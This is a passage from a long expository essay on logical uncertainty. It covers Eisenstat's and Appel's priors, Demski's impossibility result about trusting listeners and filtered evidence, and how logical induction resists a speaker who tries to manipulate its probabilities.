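### Why beliefs settle down

The bounds alone would still allow a belief to swing between them for ever. Demski's post also proves that this can't happen, and a commenter supplied a more careful version of the main step. The argument runs as follows for a sentence x with a weight of 0.001:

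1. Choose a finite set F of sentences that includes x and has all but 0.00001 of the total weight.
2. Count every draw, including sentences that the process goes on to discard. The chance that x comes up before anything outside F is at least 0.001 ÷ 0.00101, or about 99%. When x comes up, the process either keeps it or discards it because not-x already follows. So with 99% probability, draws from F alone settle the matter.
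3. What the listener has heard affects these draws only by excluding some combinations of true and false for the sentences in F. There are finitely many combinations, and an excluded one never comes back. At some point the speaker excludes the last combination it will ever exclude.
4. From then on, the probability of x stays within a range of about one percentage point, whatever else the speaker says.

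A larger set F gives a narrower range, so the probability of x converges.

The order of the statements doesn't affect the limit, because the combinations ultimately excluded depend only on which statements the speaker eventually makes. Two listeners will therefore end up with the same beliefs if their theorem provers eventually find the same theorems, even if one prover finds an axiom's strange consequences first and the other finds the welcome ones first. This answers Demski's worry about mathematicians who troll themselves, at least in the long run.

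If the speaker eventually states every theorem of PA, the listener's beliefs are fully coherent in the limit. Each theorem has probability 1 once the listener has heard it. If PA proves that A and B can't both be true, then "not both A and B" is itself a theorem, and after hearing it the listener must give "A or B" a probability equal to the sum of the probabilities of A and B. As with other fully coherent limits, no program can compute in every case how long the listener must wait for a belief to settle to within a given margin.

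### Why a program can compute the prior

By contrast, a program can compute the listener's probabilities at any given moment to any desired accuracy. It lists the ways the draws could go, separately adds up the probabilities of those that make x true and those that make x false, and stops when the remaining probability is small enough.

This always works because each new sentence kept has at least a fixed chance of settling x, namely the weight of x plus the weight of not-x. In the case with six sentences, that chance is at least 40% for A, so after ten sentences the chance that A is still open is at most 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. At each step, the program also has to add up the weights of all the consistent sentences. There are usually infinitely many, but it can stop once the unexamined sentences have a negligible total weight.

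If x and not-x each have a weight of 0.0005, about 4,600 sentences are enough to bring the open cases below 1%. Most sentences have far smaller weights, which makes the calculation infeasible in practice.

### How much protection is this?

Small weights also make the bounds weak. Only finitely many sentences can have a weight above one in a million, so the floor is lower than that for all the others. One example is "N has an even number of prime factors", where N is a thousand-digit number with no short description. If the process writes numbers digit by digit and gives each digit a chance of 1/11, the sentence has a weight below 11⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or roughly 10⁻¹⁰⁴¹, so the floor barely limits how far belief in it can fall.

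A speaker can exploit this with ordinary implications. Suppose x has negligible weight compared with ten unrelated theorems, and the speaker says that x implies each of them. The process will almost certainly reach each theorem or its negation before x or not-x. If each theorem is as likely as its negation, the probability that x is still possible after all ten is 1/1,024. It then has an even chance, so its overall probability is about 0.05%, compared with 0.1% for the coin-flip listener. Eisenstat's prior does guarantee that the speaker can't repeat such swings forever, because the belief must converge.

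The prior also treats every speaker as someone who draws statements at random from those still consistent with earlier ones, which is usually false. Suppose it gives the same weight to every claim about an individual number and very little to the claim about the total. A selective speaker who shows 30 favourable factorisations out of 100 then makes a listener with this prior as wrongly confident of a positive total as the naive listener was. So a listener can be untrollable and still handle filtered evidence badly.

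The listener doesn't correct this idea of the speaker as it hears more statements. In the case with six sentences, it always gives at least a 40% chance that the next new sentence will settle A. With a longer list of sentences and the same weights for A and not-A, the speaker could make 20 new statements that leave A open. The listener would have given that at most a 1 in 27,000 chance, yet it would still give at least a 40% chance that the next new statement will settle A. The listener is also certain that the speaker will eventually settle every sentence, but a speaker who states only theorems of PA will never settle one that is undecidable in PA.

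### Regularities the listener has to hear

Eisenstat's prior uses one of the solutions Demski had listed, which is to make the listener learn less. Suppose the speaker has said that each of a thousand numbers has an even number of prime factors. If the weights treat every claim and its negation alike, and no statement has mentioned the next number, the listener still gives that number a probability of exactly 50% of having an even number of prime factors, and a million more examples would not change this. The probability changes only when the speaker makes a statement that connects the next number with the others.

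A listener may not apply a regularity correctly even after hearing it stated. Hahn describes a problem that Paul Christiano noticed in Demski's original prior, and it carries over to Eisenstat's. Suppose the listener learns that exactly 90% of a thousand otherwise unrelated claims are true. A sensible probability for each claim would be 90%. But the process flips a fair coin for each claim as it comes up, and after about 200 claims it has used up the 100 falsehoods and must make all the rest true. The claims with the most weight, usually the shortest, come up early, so their probability stays near 50% and the falsehoods fall mostly among them.

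A version of Demski's prior that draws computer programs can learn more. In *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant and colleagues let each program print a list of sentences, possibly infinite, and keep or discard the list as a whole, so one draw can add all of PA's infinitely many axioms. They describe an approximation that improves in stages and prove that if some fast program prints only theorems, the estimate for its nth theorem at stage n approaches 1, even if the proofs of those theorems grow too quickly for the approximation to find them in time.

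Matching probabilities to frequencies remains difficult. Garrabrant and colleagues see no reason to expect that their estimates would give a remote digit of π a 10% chance of being a 7. *A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* sketches an argument that sampling programs fails even for a coin that lands on True 30% of the time.

Programs that try to predict every toss are soon wrong, and after 1,000 tosses those that have been right throughout have a combined weight of around 10⁻²⁶⁵. A program that makes no predictions about the first 999 tosses can't have been wrong about them, and it only needs to contain the number 1,000, which might reduce its weight by a factor of a million. Programs of this kind greatly outweigh those that have predicted every toss correctly, and the earlier tosses have done nothing to favor the ones that reflect the 30%. The sketch is incomplete, as its author acknowledges,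 because it doesn't cover programs that predict some of the earlier tosses.

Eisenstat's prior also requires too much computation from the listener, who must be certain of everything that follows from the statements heard by the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Checking 300 basic sentences by brute force means going through 2³⁰⁰ combinations of true and false, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. There are often shortcuts, but nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. For example, the multiplication of two binary numbers can be written as a long list of "and", "or" and "not" statements about their digits. A listener who heard that list, with the product of two large primes as the answer, would have to know the primes at once.

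### Constraints with a time limit

Appel (2018), in *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, tried to give Eisenstat's prior some of the learning ability that comes from drawing programs. The obvious approach, letting the process draw programs that print sentences, would again make the prior computable only in the limit. Such a program might print a given sentence x after any length of time or never, so there is no point at which a calculation could safely treat x as settled.

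Appel's solution was to draw programs that check sentences instead of printing them. Each program reads the whole sequence so far and accepts or rejects it within a time limit that depends on the sequence's length. Given enough time, a program could check that the sequence is consistent under the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A program could also enforce trust in another program by rejecting any sequence that contains both "the program printed s" and "not-s".

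The process keeps a pool of these programs, and each round goes as follows:

1. Draw a program at random. Add it to the pool if it keeps to the time limit, accepts the sequence so far, and has not been expelled before.
2. Draw a sentence s, and run every program in the pool on the sequence extended by s and on the sequence extended by not-s. Expel any program that runs out of time or rejects both.
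3. Compare the total weight of the programs that accept only s with that of the programs that accept only not-s. Add s or not-s to the sequence at random, with chances in proportion to the two totals.
4. Expel the programs on the losing side.

Every round adds either the drawn sentence or its negation, so the process settles x as soon as it draws x or not-x. Appel expected that a program could therefore compute the probabilities to any accuracy in a known time.

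The listener can also learn which constraints hold. On hearing a theorem, the listener removes any constraints it contradicts from the pool, but never has to remove those that all the true theorems satisfy. Suppose the true constraints have a total weight of 0.01 and their rivals 0.05. When the two conflict, the process follows the true ones only one time in six. After the theorems have reduced the rivals' weight to 0.0001, it follows the true ones 99% of the time. Appel called this part of the post "handwaving" and did not offer a full proof.

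The gap appears when a constraint accepts a sequence that it later cannot continue. Appel hoped to replace the computationally demanding consistency check with a faster one that looks only for direct clashes, such as a sequence containing p, "p implies not-q" and q. Suppose the sequence already contains "p implies q" and "p implies not-q". These are consistent only if p is false, but the faster check doesn't detect this, so it also accepts p. When q comes up, the check has to reject both q and not-q, and the process expels the check.

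A listener that runs the process forward will foresee such an accident. However well the easily computed check has worked so far, the listener becomes nearly certain that the check will one day stop applying and that less orderly statements will follow. Appel wanted a listener that could permanently believe in such a constraint.

One repair Appel suggested was to let the process stop when it gets stuck. The chances of reaching x first and of reaching not-x first would then add up to less than 1, so the listener would scale them up to total 1. In a later note, Appel reported that a program could still compute these probabilities in a known time, though with very loose bounds, and promised to write up the proof.

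Appel also pointed out a conflict between richer learning and computability that this repair doesn't address. A program can compute the prior because the process is almost sure to reach x or not-x by a known time. But a listener that learns from what it hears may come to believe that the speaker will mention neither for an extremely long time. Demski argued in 2020, in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard*, that this conflict isn't specific to any one construction.

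## Why can a listener that learns patterns not compute what an honest speaker's words imply?

A listener may be able to predict a speaker's next statement every time but be unable to work out which statements the speaker will ever make. If the listener is confident that it has the speaker's pattern right, and it trusts the speaker, the laws of probability require it to believe today whatever the speaker will say later. For some very simple speakers, no program can calculate everything the listener would have to believe.

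Demski made this argument in March 2020 in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard*. He challenged the standard advice to update on the fact that the speaker said X, which requires the listener to reason about how the speaker chooses statements. One would expect this to be hard when the speaker is a person, because people are complicated. Demski wanted to show that it can be just as hard when the speaker follows a short, fully known procedure.

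### Four properties that conflict

Demski claims that a listener who hears an endless series of statements cannot have all four of the properties below, although it can have any three.

| Property | What it requires | A listener with only the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Rich hypotheses | For any computably enumerable set of statements, a positive probability that the speaker will list that set | Eisenstat's prior |
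| Belief in honesty | P(X, given that the speaker says X at time t) = 1, whenever the listener thinks the speaker might say X at time t | One that predicts the speaker well but treats the truth of each basic sentence as an unrelated coin flip |
| Minimal consistency | P(X) + P(not-X) is at most 1 | One that gives every statement probability 1 |
| Computable beliefs | A program can calculate every probability to any accuracy | One that considers every consistent list, and every complete theory that agrees with it |

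A listener with limited computing power can still consider rich hypotheses about the speaker. It can't consider a speaker who reads out which programs halt, or one who calculates slightly faster than it does, but a slow speaker can eventually list the same theorems as a fast one. Suppose the speaker checks one possible proof at each step and says "1 = 1" whenever the check turns up nothing. The listener can easily keep pace, even if the first interesting theorem comes after a billion repetitions of "1 = 1". The listener may also have hypotheses that give only probabilities for the next statement.

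Taken literally, the first property covers speakers who say both X and not-X. A listener that trusted such a speaker would have to believe both, so it makes sense to exclude inconsistent lists. The proof needs only a speaker who lists the theorems of Peano arithmetic (PA).

Minimal consistency requires very little logic. The listener may give X and not-X a probability of 0.2 each, and it need not know how "and" and "or" work. Requiring full coherence would have made the result uninteresting, because full coherence rules out computable beliefs even without a speaker.

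### The proof

Let H be the hypothesis that the speaker lists the theorems of PA in one particular order. Suppose the listener starts by giving H a probability of 0.01, and its other hypotheses all give a probability of 1/2 to each statement that H predicts. After n statements that agree with H, the probability of H is 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99/2ⁿ).

| Statements heard, all as H predicts | Probability of H |
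|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 7 | 56% |
| 10 | 91% |
| 20 | 99.99% |

Seven statements are enough for the proof:

1. Take any theorem T. It has a definite place on the list, say the nth. If H is true, the speaker is certain to say T at step n, so the listener must give "the speaker says T at step n" a probability of at least 0.56.
2. The listener is sure that T is true if the speaker says it. It must therefore give T itself at least 0.56.
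3. If R is a refutable sentence, then not-R is a theorem and has a probability of at least 0.56. By minimal consistency, R has at most 0.44.
4. If the listener's beliefs were computable, this gap would let a program separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which no program can do.

The seven statements could all be as trivial as "1 = 1" and "2 = 2". Such statements contain almost no information about mathematics, but because they fit H, they commit the listener to a view on every theorem of PA.

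The listener's probabilities are uncomputable even before it hears the seven statements. A program that could compute these starting probabilities could also compute the later ones by division, but those are uncomputable.

### Saying it next and saying it ever

For any time t, a program can calculate the probability that the speaker says X by time t. It runs each of the listener's hypotheses for t steps, leaving out those with negligible weight, and adds up the probability of the runs in which X appears. As t grows, this total can only rise, and its limit is the probability that the speaker will ever say X. The program therefore gets better and better lower bounds on that probability, but no upper bound, because X might still appear later.

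The listener could run H forward until X or its negation appeared, but if X is undecidable in PA, neither will ever appear.

One commenter on Demski's post attributed the problem to the honesty condition, which amounts to "if the speaker will ever say X, then X is true". Because of the word "ever", there is no limit on how far ahead the listener has to look.

A listener can avoid the problem by never believing that a pattern will last forever. For example, it could suppose that the speaker will list the first t theorems and then just repeat the first one, where the listener doesn't know t. It could give each possible t a probability of 1 ÷ (t × (t + 1)), so that the list has a 1/n chance of reaching at least n theorems. It believes the theorems it expects to hear and treats the other basic sentences as coin flips. A program can compute all these beliefs.

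| After 1,000 theorems in the expected order | Probability |
|---|---|
| The speaker says the next theorem on the list | 99.9% |
| The speaker gets as far as the millionth theorem | 0.1% |
| The speaker lists every theorem | 0 |

This listener predicts the next statement very well and improves with practice, but it can't extend the pattern very far ahead. Appel's listener had a similar defect, in that it became nearly certain that a simple constraint would one day stop applying, however long the constraint had worked.

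The zero in the last row is unavoidable for any computable listener that trusts the speaker and obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Such a listener gives probability 0 to all of PA's theorems being true together. An honest speaker can list them all only if they are all true, so the listener must also give H probability 0, and no evidence can raise that probability.

A listener that gives H even a little weight ends up believing it. Suppose H starts at 0.01, the hypotheses on which the list breaks off share 0.09 in the same proportions as before, and the coin-flip rivals have the remaining 0.90. After 10 theorems in the expected order, H has just over 50%, and after 100 it has about 92%. The hypotheses that match H for a while delay its rise, but each eventually makes a wrong prediction. After 1,000 theorems, this listener and the one in the table both assign the next theorem a probability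 of at least 99.9%, but they assign vastly different probabilities to the millionth.

### Theorem or conjecture?

Demski kept the argument informal and labelled the result a theorem or conjecture. The argument needs to require minimal consistency after every update, not only at the start. Otherwise, a listener could start by giving X and not-X a probability of 0.3 each, with both true in the same impossible cases. These sum to only 0.6, but if the speaker's statements ruled out all other cases, both would rise to 1 and step 3 of the proof would fail.

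A bigger gap is that the first property covers only the possibility that the speaker lists a certain set, while the proof uses a hypothesis about one particular order. The listener could spread its probability over infinitely many orders and give each one probability 0.

In the comments, Demski restated the argument using a single, efficiently computable hypothesis that lists exactly the theorems of PA. Every theorem then has a step at which the speaker is certain to say it, as in the proof above. This repair works for any listener that gives such a hypothesis positive weight, but the first property, as he stated it, doesn't guarantee that the listener does.

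Suppose the listener thinks the speaker tosses a fair coin before each statement, moving on to the next theorem on heads and saying "1 = 1" on tails. Any complete sequence of statements now has probability 0, and the speaker is not certain to say a given theorem at any particular step. The proof still works if we replace "at step n" with "by step n". The tenth theorem on the list has a 59% chance of appearing by step 20 and more than a 99.9% chance by step 40. A trusting listener must give a theorem at least the probability it gives to hearing that theorem by any given step. If the listener gives this account of the speaker a probability of 0.56, it must again give every theorem at least 0.56.

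The listener's probability can be spread in more complicated ways, but a standard fact about probability covers them all. Let E be the event that the speaker eventually lists every theorem of PA, and suppose E has probability 0.01. For some n, there is a condition on the first n statements that agrees with E except in cases with a total probability below 0.001. E is more than 90% likely when the condition holds, so at least one series of n statements must make E more than 90% likely, and the proof can start from there.

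This step uses the addition rule for infinitely many alternatives. A listener that obeyed the rule only for finitely many could be certain that the speaker will say T some day while giving probability 0 to each particular day. Trusting what the speaker says on any given day would then give it no information about T. But according to the main theorem of *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, a program can't have such beliefs, so a computable listener can't avoid the result this way. If we exclude inconsistent lists and require minimal consistency after every update, the conjecture appears to be a theorem.

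### Nobody is perfectly honest

One objection is that no real source deserves complete trust. Even a careful mathematician makes mistakes, and a listener that knew this would not give X a probability of 1 just because someone said it.

The proof doesn't require complete trust. Suppose the listener thinks that any statement the speaker makes has a 95% chance of being true. After seven statements, it must give every theorem at least 0.95 × 0.56, or about 0.53, and every refutable sentence at most 0.47, so a program could still tell the two apart. After 20 statements, H is so probable that 51% trust would be enough. This listener may be quite sure that the speaker will make mistakes, as long as its trust in each statement stays above some fixed level over 50%, however far in the future the statement lies.

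A more suspicious listener might give the speaker a 10% chance of being perfectly honest and otherwise treat the speaker's words as worthless. Its probabilities for theorems need not exceed 1/2, but the argument still applies to its beliefs conditional on the speaker being honest. If the listener can compute the probability that the speaker is honest, and the probability that the speaker is honest and any given statement is true, it can compute these conditional beliefs by division. They would again separate the theorems from the refutable sentences once enough statements had fitted H. The listener must therefore be unable to compute at least one of these probabilities, or must have no belief about perfect honesty.

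The listener can avoid the result by letting its trust fade for statements made far in the future, for example by trusting only what the speaker says in the next thousand steps. Demski thought this was a radical change to the usual treatment of filtered evidence, which assumes that selected reports can mislead but can't be false. He would have preferred a listener that could at least suspect a speaker of being perfectly honest, and then approximate what that implies.

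### Could the listener just be wrong about the theorems?

Another commenter asked why a listener that was confident in H had to be right about what H predicts. Let T be a theorem that the speaker has not yet stated. The listener might think the speaker has a 1% chance of saying T and a 99% chance of saying not-T. The listener would be mistaken about PA, but mistakes are normal for a reasoner with limited computing power.

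Demski replied that the laws of probability don't allow this kind of mistake. H is a definite program, and it prints T at some step. If the listener gives H a probability above 50%, it must also give a probability above 50% to everything H implies. In the Bayesian picture, the listener has already worked out all the consequences of every hypothesis.

I think the commenter correctly described how any real listener would behave, and Demski showed that such a listener is not a Bayesian.

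 The listener in the commenter's example keeps its beliefs computable by letting its opinion of the speaker and its opinion of arithmetic disagree.

The dispute depends partly on what it means to believe something. A participant in the discussion suggested that believing a claim means acting as well as possible given that claim. By this definition, a listener can believe that the speaker is honest, by never contradicting what it has already heard. It can also believe H, by correctly predicting each statement as it comes. But it can't believe both together, because it would then have to give the right answer about every theorem before the speaker reaches it.

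### Is this about filtering at all?

The same commenter also doubted that the result had much to do with filtered evidence. They thought the problem was that the listener can't have a perfect model of the speaker, whether or not the speaker is honest.

The speaker in the proof works through the theorems in a mechanical order, regardless of what the listener believes. The probability that the speaker will ever say X is uncomputable even for a listener that doesn't trust the speaker, because once H has a probability of 0.56, the probability that the speaker will say X is at least 0.56 for every theorem and at most 0.44 for every refutable sentence.

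A listener that doesn't trust the speaker can predict one statement at a time and form its opinions about arithmetic separately, without estimating whether the speaker will ever say a given sentence. Trusting the speaker to be honest removes this option because it ties the probability of X to the probability that the speaker will ever say X. Demski pointed out that each of his assumptions alone is compatible with the listener having a perfect model of the speaker among its hypotheses.

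The commenter summed up the result as a conflict between assigning more than 50% probability to the speaker always being honest and assigning more than 50% probability to the speaker eventually saying each thing it will in fact say. The 50% threshold is slightly too low. If each belief has a probability of 60%, the probability that both are true could be as low as 20%, which puts no useful limit on the probability of a theorem. If each has a probability above 75%, the probability that both are true must be above 50%, and the proof works.

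Demski largely accepted the point about framing. He had come to the result by puzzling over filtered evidence, and he thought it did cause trouble for the Bayesian treatment of it. But he said it would be better to present it to people who already knew the earlier work on logical uncertainty as a negative result about extending Eisenstat's prior to learn richer patterns. A listener can't learn all of those patterns and remain computable, consistent and trusting.

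### An ideal that nobody can compute

A defender of the Bayesian treatment could accept the whole argument and still hold that probability theory describes ideal reasoning, which a limited listener should approximate as closely as it can.

This position is reasonable but gives the listener little guidance. The listener could run H for as long as it has time, believe the theorems it finds, and use some other method for the rest. With more time it would find more theorems, and its belief in each one would eventually be right. But at any given moment, it can't use the ideal to decide what to believe about a sentence it hasn't reached, or to measure how far its current belief is from the ideal one. Logical inductors are one attempt to supply a standard for those intermediate beliefs.

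The defence also makes the listener uncomputable, a drawback that is easy to miss. Philosophers have long known that no program can be fully coherent, and many have responded by requiring less coherence. Demski's listener already has to meet almost no logical requirements. A program can easily meet minimal consistency, and a program can also predict statements using a rich set of hypotheses. The listener becomes uncomputable only when it combines the two by trusting what it hears.

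### Does it ever matter in practice?

Demski admitted that he had no practical case in which the Bayesian treatment failed for this reason. In November 2023, RationalDino offered such a case in *The impossibility of rationally analyzing partisan news*, a post listed in LessWrong's *Filtered Evidence* index.

In this case, two camps of news sources each try to win the reader over, and the reader doesn't know which sources are reliable. Some sources in each camp report accurately on a selected part of the same reality. A reader persuaded by one camp will find most of its sources believable and most of the other camp's unbelievable.

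RationalDino treats the reader's beliefs as a Bayesian network, a diagram that links uncertain claims to the other claims they bear on directly. Updating such a network exactly, or even roughly, is NP-hard in general. This means that a method that was fast for every network would also give a fast way to solve a large family of problems for which nobody has found one. RationalDino argues that the two camps produce a network that is hard to update in this way, because a single report can tip the reader from one self-supporting view to the other, and it is hard to work out which report should. RationalDino adds that sources may state mathematical facts, perhaps disguised as claims about economics, which would make some updates impossible and not just slow.

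The first part of this is plausible but unproved. These hardness results concern the worst-case networks, and many networks with two camps are easy. Suppose ten sources report on 300 disputed facts, each source is either reliable or unreliable, and the facts are independent of one another once we know which camp's general view is correct. There are 2 × 2¹⁰ = 2,048 combinations of correct camp and reliable sources. For each combination, a program can handle the facts one at a time, so it needs only about 614,000 small calculations and finds the tipping point in a moment. With hundreds of sources and hundreds of facts that depend on one another, this shortcut no longer works, and the problem may become hard.

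One reader objected that if updating is intractable for everything, its being intractable for news is not very interesting. RationalDino replied that a program can approximate the update quickly if all the beliefs in the network stay away from 0 and 1, and that the difficulty comes from having two mutually exclusive world views. But a news reader who is never completely sure of any source, or of either camp, might well meet the condition for a quick approximation. Another reader asked for a precise definition of the network and a proof, and the argument needs both.

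Demski's impossibility result requires the listener to consider a speaker who lists theorems without end. Mathematical statements alone do not make updating impossible, since a listener with computable beliefs can update on any single statement to which it gives a positive probability, including a difficult theorem. If a newspaper will print at most a million more statements, a program can run any computable model of the newspaper to the end and determine what it will print. That might take far too long, but Demski's proof does not apply to limits on computing time.

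Much of what goes wrong with partisan news also has a simpler cause. The audience has the wrong idea of how the reporter chooses what to mention, and more computing power would not correct that. Zack Davis, whose conversations with Demski led to the 2020 post, gives an example in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* (2019). A coin lands heads 99% of the time, and someone tosses it 10,000 times. About 100 tosses come up tails, and a reporter who mentions only those can convince a trusting audience that the coin is heavily biased towards tails. For a listener choosing between a 99% bias towards heads and a 99% bias towards tails, 100 tails from an impartial source would multiply the odds in favour of tails by more than 10¹⁹⁹. A listener who knows that there were 10,000 tosses, and that the reporter mentions every tail, can subtract to find that about 9,900 were heads.

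Readers of the partisan-news post recommended much the same correction. They suggested learning how each outlet works and checking its reports against the text of the bill, court ruling or scientific paper.

The listener's own theorem prover is a closer match for Demski's assumptions. Someone who writes and carefully checks a program that lists every theorem of PA has good reason to be almost certain of H before the program prints anything. They also trust what it prints. By Demski's argument, they should already be almost certain of every theorem. But they will give "N has an even number of prime factors" a probability of about 50% until the program, or a faster one, settles it. It's hard to see what else they could sensibly do, so the rule they break seems to be wrong in this case.

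## What does logical induction guarantee when statements arrive in any order?

If a listener sets its probabilities by logical induction, its probability for every sentence eventually settles, no matter which true statements the speaker makes or in what order. But no program can determine when a probability has settled, and until then the speaker may be able to change it substantially.

The manipulation theorem does not apply to such a listener, because the listener does not update by conditioning and may break the rules of probability on any given day. Garrabrant and colleagues replace these rules with a requirement about betting.

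### Sentences as shares

A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The listener must both buy and sell shares at a price equal to the probability it gives the sentence. If that probability is 30%, anyone may buy a share from the listener or sell one to it for 30 cents.

Each day the listener also receives a finite set of sentences, which includes everything it received before. *Logical Induction* calls this sequence of sets a deductive process. In the paper's standard example, the set for day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (PA) with a proof of at most n characters.

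A trader is a program that places orders each day based on the prices so far. It is efficient if the time it takes to write its orders for day n grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n³.

Many shares never pay out, because the speaker may never settle the sentence. The paper therefore values a trader's holdings under every way of marking sentences true or false that is consistent with what the listener has heard so far, by the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the listener if these values have no upper limit over time but never fall below some fixed loss.

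Suppose the listener prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the speaker states the sentence on day 10, the trader has risked at most $4.50 and gains 50 cents on every share from then on. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever settles. If A costs 20 cents and B costs 30 cents, one share of each costs 50 cents. Once the speaker says "A or B", the pair is worth at least $1.

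A listener is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can exploit it, that is, make unlimited profit from it while taking limited risk. A bettor who knows more mathematics can still make some sure profit from the listener, which the traditional Dutch book standard would forbid.

### How the algorithm sets prices

*Logical Induction* gives an algorithm that meets the criterion for any deductive process. On day n it does the following:

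1. Take the first n traders from a list that includes every efficient trader.
2. Make copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scale down any order that could lose more than the copy's budget.
3. Multiply the orders of the kth trader's copy with a budget of b dollars by 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ, and add all the orders together.
4. Search for prices at which the combined orders can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

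The limits in step 4 add up to less than $1 over all time, so the combined trader's total gain stays below $1. If some efficient trader could exploit the listener, one of its budgeted copies could too. The combined trader includes a fixed fraction of that copy, and its other parts can lose only a limited amount, so it would also make unlimited profit. This contradicts the $1 limit, so no efficient trader can exploit the listener.

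Step 4 finds prices at which the traders' orders roughly cancel. Suppose only two traders trade on x. After scaling, one orders 0.25 × (0.8 − price) shares and the other orders 0.125 × (0.2 − price), where a negative order is a sale. At 60 cents, the first buys 0.05 shares and the second sells 0.05. This price is the average of the traders' estimates, 0.8 and 0.2, weighted by the multipliers 0.25 and 0.125, which set how much each trader stakes. A trader that keeps losing uses up its budget, and the price then depends on the others.

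Such prices exist only if each order changes continuously with the price. For example, a trader could buy the sentence "The price of this sentence today is below 50 cents" when it is priced below 50 cents and sell it at 50 cents or above, which would make money at every price. The paper therefore requires traders to change their orders gradually, so this trader would have to place no order at some price near 50 cents.

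### Why a speaker cannot swing a price for ever

Suppose a speaker could make the price of x fall below 0.3 and then rise above 0.7 infinitely often. A trader could buy one share each time the price fell below 0.3 and sell it when the price rose above 0.7. It would gain at least 40 cents on each swing, or at least $400 after 1,000 swings, and would never have more than 30 cents at risk.

The trader's profit doesn't depend on whether x is true, because it sells every share it buys. It also doesn't have to predict the speaker, only to trade when the price reaches the right level. Since no efficient trader can make unlimited profit this way, the swings must stop.

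The same argument works for any two prices. If the price kept moving between 0.500 and 0.501, the trader would gain a tenth of a cent each time, and these gains would also add up without limit. The price of x must therefore converge.

The full proof in *Logical Induction* limits the trader to holding at most one share, because a trader that bought 10 shares, then 100, then 1,000 could face unlimited losses. The trader also buys gradually as the price falls from 0.4 to 0.3 and sells gradually as the price rises from 0.6 to 0.7. It still gains at least 20 cents on each full swing.

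### Where the prices settle

A speaker might instead try to push the price of an undecidable sentence towards 0. A trader with $1 can profit from this as well. It buys one share when the price falls below 1/2, another when it falls below 1/4, another below 1/8, and so on. After 20 purchases it has spent less than $1 and holds 20 shares. Nothing the listener has heard refutes the sentence, so the shares are worth $20 in some of the remaining possibilities. If the price approached 0, this value would grow without limit, so the price must settle above 0. A similar argument keeps it below 1.

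*Logical Induction* also proves that if the speaker's statements never refute a sentence, its limiting price is at least C/2ᵏ, where k is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the sentence, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on the sentence. In Sam Eisenstat's prior, each sentence's weight sets a similar minimum that applies every day, not just in the limit.

Traders also force the limiting prices to be coherent. If a theorem's price settled at 95 cents, a trader could buy a share every day after the speaker stated the theorem and gain 5 cents on each. If A and B could not both be true, and the price of "A or B" settled below the sum of their prices, a trader could buy "A or B" and sell A and B for a profit.

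If the speaker eventually states every theorem of PA, the limiting prices give probability 1 to all of them being true together. No computable, propositionally coherent listener can do this, and the troll exploits that weakness. A logical inductor avoids this weakness because its prices are computable on each day but not in the limit.

These results protect the listener from the order of the speaker's statements, but not from omissions. If the speaker states "x implies y" for many theorems y but never states anything from which those theorems follow, the theorems' limiting prices stay below 1, and the limiting price of x can't be higher than any of them. A listener with its own theorem prover can avoid this by adding the prover's theorems to what it hears, so that the combined statements eventually include every theorem.

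### A speaker who reads the prices

The troll in Demski's theorem looks at the listener's probabilities before choosing the next theorem. It isn't immediately clear that a deductive process can do this, because "Logical Induction" defines a deductive process as a fixed sequence of sets of sentences and then constructs prices, which are the listener's probabilities, for that sequence.

The definition of logical induction covers a strategic speaker, as long as the speaker is a program. The algorithm sets the prices for day n using only the statements up to day n and earlier prices. The speaker can then read those prices and choose the statements for day n + 1. One program can run the algorithm and the speaker in turn, so the statements form a computable sequence of growing sets, which is all the definition requires of them. The speaker may have far more computing power than any of the traders.

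A person, or a program that tosses real coins, doesn't strictly fit the definition. *Logical Induction* excludes randomly chosen axioms for this reason in a footnote, but adds that one could build a logical inductor with access to a random bit each day. The argument against endless swings does not seem to depend on the restriction, because the trader profits from the prices alone and step 4 limits the combined trader's gains whatever the speaker says next.

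The listener receives only sentences, with no record of who said them or why, so it can't follow the usual rule for filtered evidence. PA can express claims about programs, so the listener can assign a probability to "the speaker's program will state y by day 1,000". But it has no built-in rule for discounting a statement because the speaker had a motive for making it.

### Learning from a speaker's record

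A logical inductor can nevertheless learn from how earlier statements turned out. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but PA can prove this only for one input at a time, by running the program. If the first case takes 1 day to prove, the second 10 days, the third 100 and so on, then for n > 1 the nth case is still unproved on day n. *Logical Induction* proves that the probability the listener assigns to the nth case on day n still approaches 1 as n grows. The same holds for any sequence of theorems that an efficient program can write down, however long their proofs are.

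The paper compares this to G. H. Hardy checking Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims. After confirming enough of them, Hardy could reasonably trust the next one before he had a proof. The theorem applies only if all the claims are provable, so it concerns a reliable speaker.

A speaker who repeatedly misleads the listener also creates a pattern of wrong prices that a trader can exploit. For example, the speaker might discuss a series of large numbers, half of which have an even number of prime factors. Before anyone factors each number, the speaker states implications that would drive the listener's price for "even" down to 1 cent. If this worked on 1,000 numbers, a trader could buy one "even" share in each for a total of $10 and collect about $500, because each winning share pays $1.

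If the trader learns the results too slowly, it could have more and more at risk on numbers that nobody has factored yet. *Logical Induction* proves that the listener's average error approaches 0 if an efficient program can determine the outcome of each case in the series before the listener has to price the next. Without this feedback, the paper proves only that the average error comes close to 0 again and again.

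Demski claims that a logical inductor would learn the right answer in repeated Monty Hall games, even though it is told only that the car is not behind a certain door. The theorems support this under some conditions. Suppose the contestant always picks door 1 and a program places the car in each game. When both other doors hide goats, the program also chooses which one the host opens. It bases both choices on digits that no efficient method can predict.

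1. The car is behind door 1 in a third of the games. If no efficient method based on the prices can pick out games where this is more or less common, the price of "the car in game n is behind door 1" approaches 1/3.
2. "The car in game n is behind the door the host opens" is always refutable, so its price approaches 0.
3. The car must be behind door 1, the opened door or the remaining door, so the three prices approach a total of 1.

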